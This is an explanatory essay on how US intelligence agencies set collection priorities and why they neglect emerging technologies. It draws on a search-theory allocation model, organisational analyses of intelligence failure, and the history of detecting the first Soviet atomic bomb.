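# How intelligence agencies watch emerging technologies before and after a crisis

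## How intelligence agencies decide what to watch

Intelligence agencies gather and analyse information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects for a state's leaders. One branch, scientific and technical intelligence, studies foreign research, technology and weapons development so that a rival's new weapon does not take leaders by surprise. No government employs enough agents, linguists and physicists to follow all the world's research, so agencies rank subjects, and a technology that their government thinks unimportant gets few people or none. This can last for years, until a salient incident, which is an event that suddenly makes a subject prominent to leaders and the public, whether or not it changes the underlying danger.

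Most of the public record of how governments do this ranking is American. The US intelligence community (the agencies that collect and analyse intelligence for the government) has 18 members, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits agents abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts signals. A Director of National Intelligence oversees them, manages the money Congress approves for the National Intelligence Program and sets priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). Those priorities govern both analysis and collection (gathering information through agents, intercepted signals, imagery, physical sensors or public sources).

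### From a question to a report

Suppose an official in the US Department of Energy wants to know how close a foreign government has come to enriching uranium with lasers. Staff turn her question into a requirement, which is a formal request for information. Analysts also write requirements when they find gaps in their knowledge. The requirement carries a code from the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which has ranked US intelligence topics since 2003. The code links her question to one of those topics, probably weapons proliferation, and the topic's rank affects how hard agencies try to answer it.

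A collection manager then checks whether the agencies already hold the answer and, if they do not, looks for a way to get it. Satellite photographs of a laboratory roof would reveal little about lasers. Intercepted orders for optical equipment might reveal more, and an agent among the physicists might reveal more still. The laboratory's own journal articles would cost almost nothing to read. Translators and engineers process whatever is collected, and an analyst then weighs it against other evidence and drafts a report. Senior analysts review the draft before the report goes to the official. The report may be a routine account of progress or a warning, meaning a judgement, delivered in time to act, that a harmful or important development is coming.

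In the same example ten years earlier, physicists use the lasers but no official connects them with bombs, so nobody writes a requirement. An analyst who reads about the work may suspect that it matters, but her own requirement needs a topic and a rank to compete for a satellite or an agent. The rules for getting a topic and a rank are in the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a January 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It is still the latest version in an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries whose departments need intelligence and the heads of the agencies give their views on priorities. A senior "topic expert" decides among the proposals within each topic, and only the Director may change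 the list.

An agency head may propose a subject that no department has asked about by citing a known gap in information. But someone has to argue for it against colleagues representing wars and treaties that the president is already dealing with. The same officials also have to suggest subjects to play down, and a technology that no one argues for gets dropped at this stage, even if no one has judged it harmless.

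A few officials are responsible for following technology itself. *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (National Academies, 2022) describes two of them in ODNI, a national intelligence officer and a national intelligence manager for science and technology. Both had smaller offices than the director of science and technology, whose job was to improve the American agencies' own tools. Long-range forecasting has been less secure. The Strategic Futures Group did this work for the National Intelligence Council, and its main product was a report on global trends every four years. In a fact sheet on its reorganisation under Director Tulsi Gabbard, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and of drafting a 2025 edition that ran counter to the president's national security priorities. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a forecasting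 unit that looks beyond current priorities depends on the tolerance of the people who set them.

### Tiers, global coverage and the matrix

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American intelligence agencies lost the adversary they had organized their work around, and their budgets shrank. John Kringen described what followed in *Keeping Watch on the World* (2015), an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In March 1995, after nearly two years of preparation, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 35 (PDD-35), a secret order that sorted intelligence subjects into tiers.

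In October 1995, the director of the NSA had excerpts from the US intelligence priorities, which were ranked in tiers, printed for his staff in a newsletter article now public as the NSA's *Intelligence Priorities* (1995). Tier 0 covered crises that needed urgent decisions, especially those that put American troops at risk. Tier 1A covered hostile "rogue states" and major nuclear powers: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Russia and China. Tier 1B covered cross-border problems, including weapons proliferation, terrorism, narcotics, economic developments and organised crime. A working group from several departments met at least quarterly to recommend subjects for Tier 0, and reviewed Tiers 1A and 1B once a year.

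Technology appears in these tiers mainly as weapons that officials already feared. Clinton also asked the agencies to identify emerging trends that could decisively alter world politics, but the newsletter's example is organised crime and its links with terrorism, drugs and the smuggling of nuclear materials. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, is not among the Tier 1A countries. The record is less certain for the lower tiers. The Federation of American Scientists pieced the order together from published reports in *PDD-35 Intelligence Requirements*, which describes a Tier 4 for countries of virtually no interest to the United States, along with some targets that the agencies would not collect against at all.

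The order almost immediately raised the question of who would watch everything else. In October 1996, Kringen recounted, officials added global coverage, the minimum watch that agencies should keep on subjects outside the top priorities. George Tenet, then acting head of the intelligence community, told senators in 1997 that this would include a capacity to surge, or rapidly shift collectors, analysts or money to a subject after a crisis begins. A surge needs something to start from, such as a few people who know the subject, some files, and a source or two, and global coverage is meant to keep that much in place.

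President Bush replaced Clinton's system with the National Intelligence Priorities Framework on 24 February 2003. The NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for its staff, describes a matrix that links intelligence issues to particular countries or organisations, and a process meant to keep up better with demand. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, later called the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. The matrix suits a missile programme in a named country, but it probably works less well for a technique that companies and universities in a dozen countries are developing at once, because no single government is the target and the harmful use may not exist yet.

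President Biden kept the matrix but changed the presidential order governing it. The White House's *The President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) required senior officials of the National Security Council to update the president's list at least every two years. In a crisis the Director could raise any item in the framework to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time, so on paper a neglected subject could go from the lowest priority to the highest in a day.

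### What a low rank means in practice

Kringen described global coverage as a way of managing scarcity. A low-ranked subject gets fewer collectors and fewer kinds of collection, because agents and intercept capacity go first to the subjects at the top of the list. He compared each kind of collection to a sample of reality, with one stream of reports covering leaders, another society and another weapons. Analysts who lose some of these streams know less and also lose the means of checking one account against another.

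The ranking does not determine spending either. The 2021 directive requires agency heads to ensure that the framework "informs" their budgets, which is a weak requirement, and they also have their own missions and departments to serve. Kringen wrote that the allocation of resources "only imperfectly models" the framework. He saw a tragedy of the commons at the bottom of the list. Every agency benefits if one of them maintains basic knowledge of a low-ranked subject, but the agency that does so gives up people it could have used on its own mission, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

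The rest is mostly embassy reporting and open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material. Both cost little. But open sources depend partly on journalists, who have their own priorities. Kringen cited research on disease outbreaks which found that news coverage fell at weekends and that reports on one disease could crowd out reports on another. Foreign partners also help. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand receive a version of the American matrix, so their agencies can see part of what Washington ranks low. But most partner services are smaller, and they follow their own regions and their governments' interests.

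The effect on analysts is harder to see from outside. Kringen argued that when only a few people work on a subject, they tend to keep their existing view, and fewer colleagues and managers challenge it. Agencies also cannot expect to have an experienced team ready when a crisis comes. He thought surges had become easier since the 1990s because of better computer networks and a Director with more authority across the community, but he doubted that agencies kept enough basic knowledge for a surge to build on. His main proposed remedy was a more explicit assessment of the risks of giving a subject a low rank.

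His article is one informed writer's judgement and gives no budget figures. He wrote mainly about countries, with the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 as his leading example. The argument probably applies to technologies too, though embassy reporting is a weaker fallback there because diplomats are poorly placed to judge a laboratory. On the other hand, scientists publish, so open sources may reveal more about an unclassified field of research than about a closed government.

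In *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) reached a similar view of surges and called them a perennial challenge. They also identified a problem that better organisation would not solve. Slow developments rarely prompt action because they do not seem urgent on any given day. They quoted Jack Davis, a former CIA analyst, on the dilemma this creates for analysts, who usually warn too late if they wait for hard evidence but may not be believed if they warn without it. The intelligence community created a senior post for warning in 1979, then abolished it in 2011 and made warning the duty of every analyst. Critics objected that no one would then answer for a failure.

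### Why technical knowledge takes years to build

A director can change a topic's priority rank with a signature, but getting the people and equipment to collect on it takes far longer, especially in scientific and technical intelligence, which concentrates on work that foreign scientists have not published. An officer may need months or years to recruit a single agent with access to a laboratory, and a leak can end that access at once. Satellites and other large collection systems usually take years to design and build, and cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some technical evidence also exists only briefly. An agency can collect signals from a missile test flight only if it has a receiver in range that day, so one that builds its receiver afterwards has to wait for the next test.

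Specialists are scarce for more ordinary reasons. The National Academies committee interviewed the agencies' science managers and found that salaries were often well below those at companies and universities. Hiring decisions were slow, and security investigations could delay a recruit's arrival by many months or even years. New staff had to accept limits on foreign travel and foreign contacts. Some clearances also require holders to submit their writings for government review for life, a heavy burden for an academic who might have come for a year or two.

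Each agency spends its research budget mainly on its own mission and tends to favour technologies that are close to use. As a result, scientists who might have noticed a new field early are often working on something else. The committee did not think that more hiring would solve this. It judged that the agencies could not feasibly keep in-house experts in every relevant discipline, and that token involvement in a field would not give them real awareness of it.

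### The limits of the public evidence

The US government publishes total figures for intelligence spending but does not break them down by subject. The ranking of priorities is also secret, since publishing it would show other governments what the agencies were not watching. In the 1990s, outsiders had to guess at the text of PDD-35 because the White House released neither a statement nor a fact sheet, and the president's spokesman would describe the order only in general terms. The NSA's newsletter became public in 2010, fifteen years after the agency's staff first read it.

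Historians and outside analysts infer what agencies are watching from declassified files and public statements. Declassified files can show how many people worked on a subject and what they thought, but they usually appear decades later and have gaps. Public statements come sooner but are weaker evidence. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has separate headings for artificial intelligence and quantum computing, which is good evidence that the agencies wanted to express concern about both. The headings don't show how many analysts work on either subject, and the assessment deals mainly with threats over the coming year.

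New offices are firmer evidence, because they need staff and money. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) credits the commission's findings with the creation of ODNI and the National Counterterrorism Center. The commission's report is also the best-known example of a post-mortem, an official review of how agencies performed before a surprise. Post-mortems are the richest source on what agencies neglected, because reviewers can read secret files and question the people involved. But governments order them after failures and seldom review a decision to ignore a technology that never hurt anyone, so the public record contains far more of the agencies' wrong decisions about what to watch than of their right ones.

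## Why a technology judged unimportant gets little or no collection

An agency with a fixed budget can have good reason to spend nothing on a technology, even one that later turns out to matter. It can also neglect a technology because officials misjudged the danger or because its staff kept working on what they already knew. Until the crisis comes, these three cases look alike from outside, because in each the agency has no sources and an almost empty file.

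### A model of limited effort

Search theory is the mathematics of how to search with limited ships, aircraft or time. It began during the Second World War in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, where the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide search effort among areas of sea where a submarine might be. His results first appeared in a confidential report, and he later published a revised version in *Operations Research* (Koopman 1957).

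The same reasoning applies to intelligence, with subjects in place of stretches of sea. For each subject, let p be the chance that it matters, v the stake (the value of finding out in time), x the effort the agency puts into it, and a the effectiveness of each unit of effort. Koopman's searcher cared only about finding the target, but Iida (1984) analysed a version in which the reward depends on where the target is found. Here v plays the role of that reward.

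If a subject does matter, the agency's chance of finding out with x units of effort is 1 − e^(−a·x). Each extra unit raises that chance, but by less than the one before. When a is 0.02, for example, 35 units give about an even chance, and another 35 raise it only to about 75%. The agency must choose x for each subject to maximize the sum of p·v·(1 − e^(−a·x)) within its budget.

To find the answer, compare what one more unit of effort would be worth on each subject. On a subject that already has x units, the next is worth about p·v·a·e^(−a·x). If a unit would be worth more on missiles than on smuggling, the agency gains by moving it to missiles. It should keep moving effort until the next unit is worth the same on every subject it works on. Call that common value λ. Setting the expression equal to λ and solving for x gives:

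x = (1/a)·ln(p·v·a/λ)

This holds when p·v·a, the value of the first unit, exceeds λ. If that value is less than λ, the agency does better by using the unit elsewhere, and the subject gets nothing. Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, called this logarithmic rule the most important of the wartime search formulas and thought that much of the later mathematics had done little to help real searches.

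Suppose an agency has 100 units of effort to divide among a rival's missiles, an armed group and laser enrichment of uranium, and that a is 0.02 for all three. These numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | p·v before an incident | Effort before | p·v after an incident | Effort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 50 | 63 | 50 | 42 |
| Armed group | 30 | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Laser enrichment | 4 | 0 | 50 | 42 |

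Before the incident, the first unit spent on laser enrichment would be worth 0.08, less than the λ of about 0.285. Officials see some value in the subject, but its p·v would have to rise from 4 to more than 14 before the agency spent anything on it. Even if an analyst persuaded all her colleagues that lasers were three times as important as they had believed, the allocation would not change. If p·v stayed at 4, the budget would have to reach about 227 units before any of it went to lasers.

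Then an incident involving laser enrichment raises its p·v to 50, and effort on it jumps from zero to 42. The armed group loses more than half of its share, although nothing about the group has changed. The surge also makes it harder for the next technology to get attention, because λ rises to about 0.43 and any other neglected subject now needs a p·v of about 22 to get any effort.

So a sudden jump from no collection to a great deal is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because an agency that followed the rule perfectly would do the same. But much depends on the assumed curve relating effort to results. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, wrote that the exponential form seemed fairly realistic for many military uses but had definite drawbacks in others. It probably fits agent recruitment poorly, since the first months of work may produce nothing. If effort produces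 results only after a lot of initial work, spreading it thinly over many subjects makes even less sense, and the all-or-nothing pattern becomes sharper.

### How neglect can confirm itself

In the model, officials already know p. They actually learn it partly by collecting intelligence, so an estimate that starts too low can stay too low for years.

Searchers for a lost ship or aircraft tend to correct a wrong guess as they go. They begin where they think the wreck is most likely to be, and when they find nothing they lower their estimate for that area and raise it for others. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), a study based on the hunt for Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, recounts Koopman's finding that searchers who replan this way as more effort becomes available do as well as if they had planned for the full amount from the beginning. Hong (2026), in *The true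 detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proved that under fairly ordinary conditions the chance of finding the target approaches certainty as effort accumulates, even if the searcher's first guesses were poor, provided those guesses gave the true location at least some chance.

Intelligence agencies get much less of this correction because they are not searching for a single object, where failing to find it in one place makes it likelier to be in another. A rival's missile force gives them new things to find every year, so its p·v stays high and they never shift their effort elsewhere.

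Nobody writes reports on the neglected subject, and an official may take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is happening. That inference is sound only if someone has looked. Suppose an agency gives a technology a 5% chance of mattering, spends 63 units of effort on it at the effectiveness assumed above, and finds nothing. It can reasonably lower its estimate to about 1.5%. If it spent nothing, the estimate should stay at 5%, because the lack of reports is not evidence either way. Even an official who understands this has no new evidence to correct a bad first guess.

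If the true p·v of laser enrichment had been 50 all along, an agency that believed it was 4 would have obtained only about four-fifths of the value available from its budget. A small permanent watch would sacrifice far less. On the officials' own figures, moving five units from missiles and the armed group to lasers lowers the total value by about 2%. But those five units would have less than one chance in ten of finding anything, so a token watch is a weak safeguard unless it uses unusually productive sources, such as the journals of an unclassified field.

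Low effectiveness can also keep a technology from getting any collection. An agency new to a subject has no agents near the laboratories and may not know which equipment orders to look for, so its effectiveness, a, is low. Suppose the incident raises the p·v of laser enrichment to 50, but a is only 0.005. The first unit is then worth 0.25, still below 0.285, so the formula assigns nothing to a technology that officials now consider as important as missiles.

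Most directors would rightly reject that answer, because the formula treats a as fixed. A real agency can raise it by training analysts, recruiting agents and building receivers. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) describes a searcher who must decide at each moment how to divide effort between searching and getting better at it. Such preparation produces no reports in its first year, so it is easy to postpone in every budget until the crisis arrives.

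Delay may also make the later search less productive. Morse's 1977 paper concerned the search for a target, such as a submarine, that can move away between a brief sighting and the arrival of a search vessel. In his simplest version, the target is equally likely to be anywhere it could have reached, and doubling the delay halves the largest share of that area that the searcher can ever cover. Searching for longer than the original delay adds little. A weapons programme is only loosely comparable because its laboratories stay in place, but its managers can disperse the work and tighten secrecy while nobody is watching.

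### Why agencies misjudge priorities or fail to act on them

The explanations so far rest on the assumptions that officials make honest estimates and that their staff follow those estimates. Organisational explanations drop one or the other of these assumptions.

Policymakers largely decide a technology's stake (v) through the priority ranking. If no department is responsible for the technology, the stake will look small even to analysts who think it will probably work. Dujmovic (2007), in a review of *Enemies of Intelligence* for the CIA's journal, wrote that officers serve national security badly when they treat the customer as always right. He wanted them to press policymakers for guidance and carry out requirements with some independence.

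Daily reporting may crowd out long-range work. In *Implementing Change* (2011), Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, drew on organisation theory to explain that an organisation needs both exploration, the search for new ways of doing things, and exploitation, the use of ways that already work. A report on this morning's events has a reader waiting, but a study of a field that could matter in ten years usually does not. The evidence that daily reporting displaces long-range work is indirect because it concerns readers, though analysts presumably notice what gets read. In the notes to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, mentioned that a Senate committee had deplored decision makers' habit of concentrating on the latest raw reports. He added that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff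 he never had time to read all the relevant analyses.

A shortage of scientists lowers an agency's effectiveness and can distort its view of p. Search planners distinguish detecting an object from recognising it, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains. The International Ice Patrol's radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, and operators have to work out each object's course and speed to tell them apart. Similarly, an agency may already hold a journal article or an intercepted order for lasers that nobody on its staff can interpret. In the 1990s, the NSA hired no new technologists during what George Tenet called "the greatest information technology change in our lifetimes", according to Zegart's essay for the Hoover Institution.

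Analysts may also fall into mirror-imaging, the assumption that another government will judge a technology or a choice as their own would. If their country's engineers have rejected a technique as slow and expensive, analysts may conclude that nobody will use it. A government with fewer alternatives, or in more of a hurry, could reasonably decide otherwise. This mistake is hard to catch because the engineers whom analysts consult may be right about the technique's faults.

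Even good judgements can fail to reach an agency's leaders. Zegart described an example devised by the political scientists Bendor and Hammond, in which a director warns the president only if at least two of three bureau chiefs report concern. Each chief does so only if at least two of three subordinates are worried. Five of the nine subordinates see rising terrorist activity. If the agency divides its bureaus by region, three of those five work in one bureau and the other two are in separate bureaus, so only one chief reports concern and the director doesn't warn the president. If it divides them by type of terrorist group, two chiefs report concern and the director does warn the president. Warnings about a technology developing in several countries at once could be lost in the same way if each office follows only one country.

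Zegart argues more broadly that agencies resist change even when their leaders see the need for it. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), she attributes this to the nature of bureaucracies, the fragmented structure of the federal government, and the self-interest of presidents, legislators and officials. In *Spying Blind*, her book on the same attacks, she blames organisational weaknesses for 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the plot.

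In January 2000 the CIA photographed Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the 9/11 hijackers, at a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. It knew his full name and that he had a US visa, but it did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 2001, nineteen days before the attacks. The book's first chapter, *An Organizational View of 9/11*, explains that the CIA had never been in the habit of listing al-Qaeda members because its procedures dated from the Cold War, when there was little need to keep foreign terrorists out of the country. Organisation theorists call a once-useful routine that has become obsolete a competency trap.

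Terrorism fits the allocation model poorly because it was not a low-ranked subject. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) formally made it the top priority in 1998, but on September 11, 2001, only 6% of its personnel worked on counterterrorism. Tenet declared war on Osama bin Laden in a December 1998 memo, but in September 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center still had just five analysts assigned to him. The intelligence agencies' weaknesses were also known. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for the agencies, of which 35 were successfully carried out and 268 led to no action. Johnson and Madin make the same point in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy*, writing that officials had long known about the flaws in American counterterrorism but did not correct them until some 3,000 people had died.

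Zegart also doubts that money is the main obstacle. In the Hoover essay she noted that American intelligence spending fell by roughly 20% in the 1990s and then grew by 49% in real terms between 2001 and 2022. She judged that the agencies adapted poorly in both periods, first to terrorism and then to new technologies, and that the surge in counterterrorism money kept them focused on terrorism as it was ceasing to be the main threat. The published totals can't establish this, and she called any outside analysis of how efficiently the agencies spend "an exercise in speculation". If she is right, though, a larger budget might not reach neglected subjects the way it would in the model, because established offices can absorb the increase.

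### The argument that surprise is unavoidable

Joshua Rovner and Austin Long dispute her reading of the attacks. In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), a published exchange with Zegart, they replied that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the attacks themselves. They called 11 September a national failure rather than an intelligence failure, and questioned whether a new kind of threat requires a reorganisation. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021) likewise pointed out that the CIA had set up a special unit on bin Laden well before he became widely known, and that the annual threat assessment of early 2001 named terrorism, and his group specifically, as the leading danger to the United States.

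These facts are compatible with Zegart's. An agency can identify a danger correctly and still assign too few people to it. The dispute is over whether more people or a better structure would have changed the outcome. Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, doubts it. In his essay in Immerman, Betts and colleagues' *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), a collection on the American intelligence community, he argues that more of the fault lies with policy, or with the link between policymakers and analysts, and that better intelligence does not necessarily lead to better results.

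Betts had argued more generally in his 1978 article that no reorganisation can prevent strategic surprise, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgements are ambivalent and reforms decay. He described many sources of error as "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies". He blamed the major failures mainly on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

An agency that wants to miss fewer dangers has to raise more alarms, and false alarms damage its credibility. Betts gives an Israeli example in his notes. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it did in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. An agency that raised the alarm about every promising technology would probably lose credibility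 in the same way before long.

In *Enemies of Intelligence*, the 2007 book that Dujmovic reviewed, Betts sorted the causes of intelligence failure into three groups. Outside enemies are adversaries who hide and deceive. Innocent enemies are organisational faults, such as gaps in coverage and missing skills. Inherent enemies are the limits of the human mind and of intelligence work itself, and reform can do little about them. Betts wanted policymakers to set priorities and accept that an occasional disaster would follow. For example, they could not consolidate resources and still expect worldwide coverage.

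He still saw value in more collection, because he thought the main intelligence failure before the 2001 attacks was collecting too little unambiguous information. But a maximum collection effort has drawbacks, including a loss of focus and danger to the ships and aircraft involved, such as the USS *Pueblo*, which North Korea captured in 1968. As a modest practical step, he proposed that every major estimate include the views of a generalist who argues that the future may break with the past. That could draw attention to a neglected technology, since specialists in established subjects have little reason to raise it.

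Zegart accepts part of this. She quotes Betts's remark that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, but answers that the American agencies were nowhere near the best. Betts allows that better procedures can help marginally. They disagree about how much of the neglect is avoidable. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) restated the puzzle as two propositions drawn from Betts, that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure and that such failures are inevitable anyway. If both are true, the kind of ignored memo an investigator finds after a failure probably exists in every agency, including those that performed well.

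### Telling a sensible bet from a mistake

A surprise does not prove that the bet was bad. Hong constructed searches in which the best plan given the searcher's beliefs had a lower true chance of success, throughout the search, than another plan. No one can identify the truly best plan in advance without knowing where the target is, so it is fairer to judge officials by what they knew or could have learned with reasonable effort. Betts similarly says that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons.

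Suppose an agency ignores twenty technologies and correctly gives each a 5% chance of causing a crisis within ten years. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one crisis is about 64%. If a crisis occurs, investigators will find that the agency had no collectors on the technology that caused it, and perhaps that nobody followed up on a warning, even though all twenty estimates were correct.

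A good record of prediction proves little. Betts repeats a story in his notes about a retired researcher who had served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues came to him every year with predictions of war, he denied them all, and he "was only wrong twice". Judging his record means considering the stakes as well as the number of errors, and the same is true for an agency that has safely ignored nineteen technologies out of twenty.

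Records from before a crisis can help to distinguish a sensible bet from a mistake. The strongest sign of a sensible bet would be a document giving reasons for the low rank, such as a judgement that a technique was fifteen years from working. Historians can compare those reasons with what scientists knew at the time. If nobody wrote down a reason, officials may never have made a decision. Even if the original judgement was sound, officials made a mistake if they ignored new evidence, such as a test, a purchase or a published result, that should have raised their estimate of p.

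It also matters how hard the missing information was to get. An agency can more easily justify not recruiting an agent in a closed laboratory than not reading that laboratory's publications. Investigators should also ask what the extra effort would have displaced, a question that public debate tends to skip. A review of Betts's book at Lawyers, Guns & Money (2008), a political blog, complained that every failure brings calls for more resources without much attention to what those resources would add. If the staff were following an enemy army, leaving them there may have been right. The neglect also did little harm if the staff could not have learned anything about the technology, or if their leaders had no way to use a warning.

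The comparison should include successes, but they are hard to find. Cynthia Grabo, a former American warning analyst, explained in *Warning Intelligence* that officials can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster, and that "a non-event attracts no attention".

The timing and direction of later changes in effort also help test whether an agency made a sensible bet. If it did, it should add effort when the facts change, even if the new facts never reach a newspaper. If it ranks a technology highly and still assigns hardly anyone to it, Zegart's account of resistance fits better than the allocation model. If strong evidence had been available for years but effort rose only after a public shock that added little to that evidence, the earlier estimate was probably a mistake.

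## The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials expected that to last for years. General Leslie Groves had directed the wartime bomb project and J. Robert Oppenheimer had led its laboratory. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, a 1996 account by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three scientists who had worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, reports that in April 1947 both men still thought the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb. American officials took the prospect of a Soviet bomb seriously, but until September 1947 no American agency was responsible for detecting a Soviet test. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

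### Strauss's question

Lewis Strauss, a former banker and naval reservist, was one of the first commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme. In April 1947 he asked whether anyone was ready to detect a Soviet test, and learned that no one was. He thought detection was possible because monitors had picked up radioactive debris thousands of miles from American tests, although those monitors had known when to look.

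In June, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, head of the Central Intelligence Group (which became the CIA that autumn), estimated that a working system would take two years. The AEC's chairman rejected the delay. Strauss went to James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, who at first could not believe that nobody was keeping watch. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, which draws on Strauss's memoirs, Strauss then threatened that if the armed forces would not do the job, the AEC would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots, and Congress would discover that there had been no monitoring at all.

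Forrestal passed the matter to Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff. On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower made the Army Air Forces, which became a separate service two days later, responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. His directive covered collecting and analyzing the evidence, but it provided no money and set no priority. This account comes from a secret history of the project that Northrup and Rock wrote for the CIA's journal in 1966. Doyle Northrup had been technical director of AFOAT-1 (Air Force Office of Atomic Energy-1), the Air Force unit that did the work. Sources give either December 1947 or August 1948 as the unit's founding date.

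### Whether it would work, and who would pay

The Air Force could try to detect a distant explosion by its vibrations in the ground, its sound in the air or its debris. Oppenheimer doubted all three methods. A bomb exploded high in the air would not cause an earthquake, its sound might fade within a few hundred miles, and its debris particles would be too few and too small to find. In December 1947 a panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that the techniques existed "either potentially or actually".

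Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company that made radiation instruments, answered his objection. The company had learned of the secret project by chance in January 1948, when one of its engineers was repairing equipment at an Army laboratory and heard about a large order for instruments. In March Henriques attended an Air Force meeting where participants concluded that only the seismic method had promise, and only for explosions on the ground. He spent most of that night calculating in his hotel room and decided that the vaporised bomb would cool and condense into particles large enough for a filter to trap.

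The Air Force tested his idea a few weeks later during Operation Sandstone, a series of American bomb tests at Eniwetok in the Pacific in April and May 1948. Aircraft carrying filters made from paper developed for protection against chemical weapons collected usable debris thousands of miles from the explosions. The seismic and acoustic results were disappointing. Weather observations showed planners that aircraft should fly along a line across the Pacific to meet air moving east from the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's directive had come without funds, so the AEC lent money left over from the wartime bomb project, which Strauss helped obtain, and other agencies advanced the rest.

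The argument over cost continued after the success at Sandstone. That August AFOAT-1 proposed a research programme of $30 million for the 1949 fiscal year. The Pentagon's Research and Development Board, which controlled such spending, referred it to a committee under Oppenheimer. The committee would pay only for work on debris and for studies of how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. It rejected further acoustic research because the method had shown little promise at long range and gave ambiguous results. The Air Force appealed and lost, and the $30 million shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million. Oppenheimer had been wrong about debris, but the committee's doubts about the acoustic method were reasonable given the evidence from Sandstone.

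The Air Force set up the network it could afford, the "Interim Surveillance Research Net", which was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. It employed about 1,300 people. Starting in April, weather aircraft flew two missions a day from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan. Each plane carried paper filters, which technicians checked for radioactivity after it landed.

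The Navy developed a cheaper method, which collected radioactive debris from rainwater. Early in 1948 its scientists noticed that a radiation detector on a laboratory roof in Washington gave higher readings when it rained, because rain washes radioactive particles out of the air. They borrowed a technique from the city's waterworks, where operators added aluminium sulphate to make suspended dirt clump together and sink. In the Virgin Islands, where people drank rainwater stored in cisterns, they treated 2,500 gallons this way and brought back five gallons of sludge, which contained debris from the Sandstone nuclear tests. The laboratory classified the report so highly that two of the scientists who wrote it could not at first read it. By April 1949 the Navy was collecting rain on clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska. Friedman and colleagues recalled asking for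 $80,000 for a network of such stations when AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its flights. Critics objected that the Navy's method depended on rain falling in the right place.

### From a filter paper to the president's statement

By September 1949 the network had produced 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as volcanoes, earthquakes or ordinary changes in background radiation. Aircraft contaminated at Eniwetok had caused some early confusion. The staff used this experience to adjust the alarm, and on 1 August they lowered the threshold for aircraft filters from 100 radioactive counts per minute to 50.

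On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. The paper registered 85 counts per minute, too few to trigger an alert under the threshold used in July. A second paper from the same flight registered 153, so the debris would probably have triggered an alert under the old threshold too, but by a narrower margin. The crew did not know what the filters were for, only that they had to change the paper every three hours.

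Technicians in Alaska measured the first filter repeatedly to see how fast its radioactivity faded, and the second went to Tracerlab's laboratory in California. The measurements increasingly suggested that the radioactivity came from recent nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. In the Washington centre where staff plotted the readings, a chart from that Friday's intelligence briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely date of the first Soviet test.

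Over the Labor Day weekend, AFOAT-1 sent more aircraft to intercept the cloud. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, of which 167 exceeded 1,000 counts per minute. The United States told the British government that the air mass would pass north of Scotland, and Britain ordered its own sampling flights. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence, according to Burr (2009), an archivist's collection of declassified documents on the test. On 9 September, Hillenkoetter told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia (History News Network, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 2019).

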